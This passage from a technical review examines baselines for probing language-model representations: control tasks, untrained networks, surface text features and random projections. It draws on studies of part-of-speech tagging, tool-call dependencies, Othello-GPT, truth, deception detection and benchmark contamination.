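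Selectivity on the random copy is misleading too. Prompting has the highest selectivity there, at 5.5 points, although it has learned almost nothing. The most common label covers 12.6% of tokens in the real task and 6.6% in the control task, so a method that always predicted the most common label would have a selectivity of 6.0 points.

The probes may also have had too little training to make full use of the random copy. On the Penn Treebank, Zhang and Bowman's probes reached 90% using only random word vectors. The corpus and tags differ here, but an MLP that recognised most words should still score well above 47.9%. Li and colleagues trained every method for one pass through the data, and more passes might have raised the scores on the random copy.

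### Training can raise or lower control accuracy

Training GPT-2 made random labels easier to learn, while training ELMo's recurrent layers made them harder to learn. One likely reason is that the two untrained networks differed. Hewitt and Liang's untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors, so words were easy to recognise before training the recurrent layers could make them less distinct. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including the token embeddings.

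Results from other models do not settle the direction. In the Pythia models that Wang and colleagues probed, control scores barely changed after the first training step, when the weights are still almost entirely random. So a random transformer does not always make word labels hard to learn. They probed each layer separately, with ten passes through the data, which may be why they did not see the large gap found in GPT-2.

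In two larger models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, Li and Subramani found that probe accuracy on the dictionary form tended to fall during training while its selectivity rose, so control accuracy must have fallen further. They interpret the change as the models suppressing irrelevant correlations, but it could also mean that words became harder to recognise.

Because the direction varies, researchers cannot correct for this effect with a standard adjustment. They have to measure control accuracy on each representation they compare.

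### What each comparison holds fixed

Each baseline changes one part of the experiment, and the disagreements arise when researchers use it to answer a question about another part.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | What else can cause a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained encoder | Labels, probe design, data | Encoder weights | Words are easier or harder to recognise |
| Real and control task | Encoder, probe design, inputs | Labels | One set of labels is simpler than the other |
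| Selectivity of two probes | Encoder, both sets of labels | Probe design | One probe reads word identity better |
| Selectivity of two layers or encoders | Probe design, both sets of labels | Representation | Words are harder to recognise in one of them |

Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison is of the last kind, because it varies both the labels and the representation. Each selectivity figure compares two sets of labels on the same representation, and the two figures come from different layers.

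In the GPT-2 case, the random copy shows how well a probe can do without anything GPT-2 learned, while the control task on the trained network shows how well the probe can memorise with the help of what GPT-2 learned. The control task is more relevant to a high score on the trained network, because any memorising would have happened there.

### Running the control task on both networks

An obvious repair is to run both tasks on both networks. Let R be accuracy on the real task and C accuracy on the control task, with subscripts for the trained and untrained networks. Subtracting the effect of training on the control task from its effect on the real task gives

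(R_trained − R_untrained) − (C_trained − C_untrained).

Rearranging the terms turns this into the selectivity on the trained network minus the selectivity on the untrained one. The combined number therefore has the same weakness as comparing selectivity between layers. Its two parts are more informative when kept separate:

| Probe | Effect of training on real accuracy | Effect on control accuracy | Difference |
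|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | +0.9 | −4.5 | 5.4 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | +0.3 | −10.5 | 10.8 |
| ELMo layer 2, MLP | −0.1 | −7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2, linear | +50.7 | +13.0 | 37.7 |
| GPT-2, MLP | +46.1 | +23.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-2, prompting | +81.1 | +66.8 | 14.3 |

(The ELMo rows show only the effect of training the recurrent layers.)

For ELMo's layer 2, the last column is large even though training barely changed tagging accuracy. For prompting, the last column is fairly small even though training raised tagging accuracy by 81 points. Accuracy on random labels rose almost as much, so a lot of the gain probably came from general improvements, such as making words recognisable and letting the prefix steer the network. The linear probe gained 51 points on real tags but only 13 on random ones, which is better evidence that training organised GPT-2's representations by part of speech.

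### Comparing probes that memorise equally well

Another fix is to compare representations only when their probes do about equally well on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's results allow a rough comparison of this kind for ELMo. Their rank-10 linear probe on layer 1 scored 97.0% on the real tags and 64.0% on the random ones, while the unrestricted linear probe on layer 2 scored 96.6% and 65.2%. Layer 1 still has slightly higher tagging accuracy, even though its probe is slightly worse at memorising the random tags.

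Voita and Titov's results on the test set agree. An MLP with 100 hidden units on layer 1 reached 97.6% on the real task and 86.4% on the control task, while a two-layer MLP with 1,000 units per layer on layer 2 reached 97.3% and 89.4%. Neither comparison is fully fair, because the probe designs differ and a smaller probe on layer 2 might also have memorised less without losing accuracy. But the comparisons make it unlikely that layer 1 is ahead only because its probes memorise more.

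Replacing accuracy with codelength does not resolve the disagreement. In Voita and Titov's online code, the real tags take 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2, which favours layer 1. The random labels take 515 kilobits with layer 1 and 717 with layer 2, so layer 2 has the larger gap between the two tasks. Comparing the layers by the share of the control probe's errors that disappear on the real task gives a mixed answer. This share is about 90% for both layers with the linear probe, but with the MLP it is 75% for layer 2 and 63% for layer 1.

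Layer 1 also leads under conditional probing, though by half as much. The evidence therefore does not support ranking layer 2 above layer 1 for parts of speech.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues extend the matching idea to a range of probes. One of their measures of a probe's complexity is its training accuracy on shuffled labels. They summarise each curve of accuracy against complexity with the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, but advise against reporting that number alone.

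Even this method sometimes ranked static fastText vectors above BERT on part-of-speech labelling and on naming the relation between two linked words. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which a probe can largely solve from the word alone. They recommend full dependency parsing instead, where BERT and similar encoders did far better than static vectors.

Hewitt and Liang's dependency-edge results also suggest that the two baselines agree more often on tasks that depend on context. With the bilinear probe, ELMo's layer 1 beat the untrained encoder by 9.8 points in accuracy (89.7% against 79.9%) and by 11.0 points in selectivity. Layer 1 also beat layer 2 on both measures, although its lead in selectivity was only 6.7 to 6.2. The paper describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe on both tasks, but its figures for the bilinear probe here contradict this. The baselines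 still give opposite answers on this task with the MLP probe, where layer 1 was three points more accurate but layer 2 was 2.4 points more selective.

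## Which baselines studies of large language models use

Researchers still run control tasks for words. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) reported that probes on RoBERTa reached 96% accuracy on parts of speech and 63% on random word labels, a selectivity of 33 points. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed Llama models for properties such as whether a noun refers to something animate. At a reviewer's request, they added a control task with random labels and a test in which the models processed each word without its sentence.

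Researchers need other baselines for properties of a whole text or situation, such as whether a statement is true, whether an argument is deceptive, or how one step of a task depends on another.

### Few examples and many dimensions

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 950,000 labelled words, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers. A probe for a property of whole texts may have only a thousand labelled examples, and the vectors are longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 in Qwen3-32B. When the vectors have more numbers than there are training examples, even a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of those examples perfectly, so it is not weak in this setting.

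Testing a probe on new examples shows whether what it learned carries over, but doesn't identify what that was. Suppose a researcher collects 500 honest and 500 deceptive answers, and the deceptive ones tend to be longer. A probe can then score well by detecting length. Permuting the labels would not reveal this, because it breaks their link to length as well as their link to deception. The most direct test is a surface baseline that predicts the label from length or wording alone.

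*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. One of its controls scores exactly 0.500 by construction, which confirms that the code works, but the paper warns that such a control "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own". Its more demanding baselines use elapsed time, the model's confidence, or the brightness, contrast and motion of the images. The image baseline scored between 0.576 and 0.659 without using a language model.

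### Dependencies between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested one result against permuted labels, an untrained network and several surface baselines. They had Qwen3-32B act as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up a customer or fetching an order. A call depends on an earlier one if it uses that call's output. For example, a call that fetches a customer's order may need the customer ID that an earlier call returned.

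Sun and Kazakov labelled a pair of calls as dependent if any string of at least four characters from the first call's output reappeared in the arguments of the later call. Of the 1,129 pairs, taken from 105 conversations, 286 were dependent. They averaged the activations at the end of each call over seven layers, which gave 10,240 numbers per pair. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to predict the dependency and tested it on held-out conversations.

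| Predictor | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | |
| Permuted labels, average of 500 shuffles | 0.491 | 0.378 |
| Permuted labels, highest of 500 shuffles | 0.565 | 0.304 |
| Untrained network and position | 0.738 | 0.131 |
| Position | 0.792 | 0.077 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 | 0.041 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 | 0.039 |

(The paper gives a lead of 0.041 over position and tool names, slightly less than the difference between the two scores.)

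The large lead over permuted labels rules out only chance. Sun and Kazakov call this comparison a Hewitt–Liang control, but it is a label permutation. They also report p < 0.0001, but with 500 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

Position explains much of the probe's score, because the agent usually looks up the customer, then fetches the order, then changes or cancels it. A baseline using only five numbers, including the positions of the two calls and the distance between them, reaches an AUROC of 0.792. Adding the names of the two tools raises this to 0.823. A baseline of 36 features, which also measures how much text the first call's output shares with the second call's arguments, reaches 0.830. The apparent effect therefore shrinks from 0.378 to about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's lead over this last baseline is 0.012 to 0.063, so the lead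 is probably real but small. Position is also a shortcut in chains of reasoning, where Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for it by randomising labels position by position.

Sun and Kazakov defined a dependency as a text match, so a program that ran the same match would label every pair correctly. Their text-overlap baseline scores lower because its 36 features summarise the overlap too coarsely, so it is not the ceiling on text-based prediction that they describe. The size of the probe's lead therefore depends on how much of the matching the baseline does.

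The untrained network is a weaker baseline than position. A probe given both its activations and position scored 0.738, 0.053 below position alone. The loss must come from fitting the probe, which had to find five useful numbers among more than 10,000 others with about a thousand examples. Part of the 0.131 gap between the trained and untrained networks reflects this difficulty, though Sun and Kazakov attribute all of it to training. The same difficulty may also have lowered the trained network's probe score, in which case the 0.04 lead understates what its activations add.

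A probe on Qwen's input embeddings scored 0.205, far below chance. Sun and Kazakov reversed its predictions to get 0.795 and concluded that the embeddings already contain information about dependencies. But leaving out one conversation at a time can push a score below chance even when the input contains no information. If the left-out conversation has many dependencies, the remaining data have fewer, and a probe that has learned only how common dependencies are will predict too few for that conversation. Sun and Kazakov weighted the two classes equally, which should counter at least part of this effect, so the cause of the low score is unclear.

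### What still supports the tool-call result

When Sun and Kazakov compared only pairs with the same two tool names, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.774. Tool names cannot help in that comparison, although position can.

They also relabelled the pairs with a stricter rule, which counts a dependency only if one call returns an ID and a later call uses it in an ID field. This excludes accidental string overlaps. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.947 and position's fell to 0.658, a lead of 0.289. Tool names may predict these labels well, since a tool that finds users returns a user ID and certain other tools require one, but the paper compares the probe only with position here. It also gives two counts of the original dependencies, 286 in the main experiment and 414 in this comparison, so it is unclear whether both used the same labels.

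The probe did even better on indirect dependencies, where one call feeds a second and the second feeds a third. Its AUROC for these was 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position. Its lead averaged 0.155 over three seeds and was 0.134 with Llama-3.3-70B. On two other sets of multi-step tasks, it led position by 0.161 and 0.060. On TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once, the probe added nothing beyond position (−0.02). Sun and Kazakov had predicted this, because such plans tend to list calls in the order of their dependencies. But TaskBench is also the only test with dependency labels from the benchmark's own developers, so the probe has not beaten position on any labels of that kind.

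In another experiment, Sun and Kazakov replaced an ID in a tool's output with a different valid ID. This barely changed the dependencies the probe predicted, while replacing the whole output with an empty result changed them considerably. They infer that the probe tracks the structure of the dependencies, not particular values. However, the experiment does not rule out that the probe relied on position and tool names, since such a probe would also be insensitive to a swapped ID.

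The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some information about dependencies is easier to read from the activations than from a few simple features. It does not show that the agent uses this information. When the researchers replaced activations at the earlier call with those from another conversation, the probe's output shifted slightly, but the agent's next tool call never moved closer to the one in the other conversation.

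### Untrained networks and the Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, compared probes on the trained network with probes on an untrained copy. A nonlinear probe mislabelled 1.7% of the board's squares when it used the trained network's activations and 26.2% when it used the untrained copy's. This large difference is strong evidence that training made the board easier to read from the activations.

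Here too, simple features are a harder baseline to beat than the untrained network. A nonlinear classifier given Garg's record of which player placed each disc, which ignores every flip, predicts about 80% of squares correctly, compared with about 74% for the probe on the untrained copy. The two studies used different amounts of probe data, so this comparison is approximate. The untrained network's random layers mix the moves together, so the probe has to separate them, whereas the record contains the useful facts directly.

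The 2022 study's linear probes labelled 76% to 79% of squares correctly on the trained network, only slightly more than the nonlinear probe did on the untrained copy.

### When the wording contains the answer

Garg also computed text-only baselines for three other well-known claims about language models. These baselines use n-grams, which are short sequences of neighbouring characters or words. For names of places and people, Garg counted sequences of two to four characters. For statements and conversations, the baseline also used single words and pairs of words. The table compares them with the published probes, and a range in the last column covers several models or properties:

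| Property | Measure | Text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of US places | R² | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | R² | 0.60 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Dates of entertainment works | R² | 0.16 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | R² | 0.45 | 0.56–0.75 |
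| Users' age, gender, education and social status | accuracy | 92–98% | 94–98% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 49% | 97% |

For New York City, the text baseline beats the probe on Llama-2-7B and roughly matches the one on Llama-2-70B. Many of the place names contain a borough or a number, which a classifier can use to estimate the location. The larger model may simply make better use of such cues, although the original researchers suggested that larger models may form maps of a city.

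The text baseline can beat the probe even though the model received the same name, because the probe uses only the activations at the name's last token, where the spelling may be hard to read. The model may therefore still have a map even if the probe does worse than the baseline. Conditional probing, which gives the probe both the text and the activations, would better test whether the activations add information beyond the text.

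The user attributes come from a 2024 study in which language models played users of a certain age, gender, education or social status. The researchers probed Llama-2-Chat for these attributes and reported accuracies of 94% to 98%, all within the 95% confidence interval of Garg's text baseline. The baseline was just as accurate when given only the user's side of the conversation. Its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat. Since the role-played users had instructions to reveal the attribute, high accuracy on these conversations cannot show whether the model forms its own representation of a user.

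### Truth, deception and changes of wording

In a 2023 study of true and false statements, the text baseline was close to chance on most of the datasets but reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". A linear classifier can make this comparison itself by learning a weight for each number from its training labels and subtracting the second number's weight from the first's. The sign of the result shows which number is larger.

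Testing on a different kind of statement removes this shortcut. When Garg trained the text baseline on number comparisons and tested it on translations from Spanish, it was right 49% of the time, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the baseline scored 50% and the probes scored between 96% and 99%. Shared wording cannot explain these results, so they are much better evidence for a general representation of truth than high accuracy on a single dataset is.

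Other surface features can still vary with the label or the difficulty of the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies how probes for truth behave as tasks become harder. Its harder statements are also longer by construction, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out an effect of length. Whether a statement was affirmative or negated also affected its probes.

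Probes can also beat text baselines when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes language models for the capabilities that a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the requirement in question 79% of the time. An n-gram classifier and a classifier on E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, both scored about 62%. The comparison with E5 is useful because any good text encoder might have made the requirement easy to detect.

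*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes ones. It also trained simple text classifiers on the same data and kept the best one, which used TF-IDF, a method that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. This classifier did significantly worse than the best probe on the evaluation datasets. As with truth, texts from another source were the harder test for the classifier.

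*Caught in the Act* (2025) trains linear probes to detect deceptive arguments and uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the same arguments, as its baseline. This comparison helps a developer decide which detector to use. A high score for GPT-4o would not mean that the arguments contain a simple cue, however, because GPT-4o can judge an argument by understanding it. Checking for one would require a word-count or length baseline.

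### Surface controls for contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. *Excess Separability* examines whether a probe can detect contamination by distinguishing suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen. The two sets may also differ as text, however. An earlier study reported an AUROC of 0.698 for such a probe, using Wikipedia passages from before and after the model's training cutoff, but other researchers showed that a classifier with no access to the model can separate passages by date. When the earlier study tested its probe on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, where the split did not depend on dates, the AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519.

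*Excess Separability* requires two main controls. The first repeats the whole analysis with random labels assigned to the questions, which can reveal errors in the procedure. The second is a strong surface baseline that combines the model's input embeddings, character sequences, simple features such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. The paper also matches the two sets of questions by length and splits the reference questions in half to check whether the method finds a difference where none should exist.

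The obvious next step is to subtract the surface baseline's accuracy from the probe's. The paper shows with simulated data that this can produce false alarms. None of the simulated models had seen the suspect questions, and the test should have reported contamination in 5% of cases:

| Numbers in the surface baseline's input | Baseline accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
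| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

With only a few hundred questions, it is harder for a classifier to learn the same difference from a larger number of input features. Adding features to a text baseline can therefore lower its accuracy and widen the probe's lead without any change in the model, so a baseline with thousands of word features can be too easy to beat. Sun and Kazakov's surface baselines have an advantage over the probe in this respect, because they use at most a few dozen inputs and the probe uses 10,240.

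*Excess Separability* compares layers with one another instead of subtracting a baseline. It weights each layer's accuracy so that the weights sum to zero, which cancels out any baseline that is the same for all layers. However, how easily surface differences can be detected also varies between layers, by as much as 29 percentage points in one test on real models. The paper estimates this variation from two groups of reference questions and corrects for it, but the estimate is very noisy. Including that uncertainty raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and none of its tests showed contamination.

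### Random projections and judgements of blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a similar set of controls in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* to study how language models assign responsibility and blame. They probed five models for whether a person in a story acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

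| Possible explanation of the score | *Excess Separability* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or an error in the procedure | Random labels | Shuffled labels |
| The large number of dimensions | Single random directions and random projections to 16, 64 or 256 dimensions | Random projection to 64 dimensions |
| Wording | Combined surface baseline | TF-IDF on the story |
| Other differences between texts | Matching by length | Testing on new types of story |

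A random projection replaces each activation vector with a smaller set of random mixtures of its numbers. Suppose the activations of two equally common classes vary by the same amount σ in every direction, and the class averages are a distance D apart. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(D/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A projection from d to k dimensions keeps about k/d of the squared distance and leaves σ the same, so accuracy falls to about

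Φ(√(k/d) · D/2σ).

Projecting from d = 4,096 dimensions onto k = 64 random ones shrinks the distance D between the classes to an eighth. If D was originally 4σ, accuracy drops from 97.7% to 59.9%, or to about 51% with a single random direction. The calculation is the same whether the classes differ in blame or in length, so beating a random projection does not rule out that the probe relies on a surface feature such as length. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a projection does almost as well as the full vector, the property may be tied to one of the high-variance directions or spread across many.

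The probes of Yu and colleagues beat the shuffled-label baseline in all five models and generally beat the random-projection baseline. They also beat the text-based TF-IDF baseline at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but Yu and colleagues do not claim this for the two smallest models.

The text baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. Several of the stories involve more than one person, and the correct label depends on which person is being judged. In one, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are inside the building, while the platoon leader and the soldier do know. The paper's description suggests that the baseline received only the story, in which case it had to give the same answer for all three people. The language model also received the question, which names the person to judge. Adding the question to the baseline's input would make the comparison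 fairer.

The reasoning that the models wrote before giving a judgement is not needed to explain the probes' scores. The main probes used activations from after that reasoning, which could have given them an advantage over the text baseline, since the baseline did not see it. But when Yu and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, average accuracy was slightly higher, at 73.8% compared with 71.1% for the main probes.
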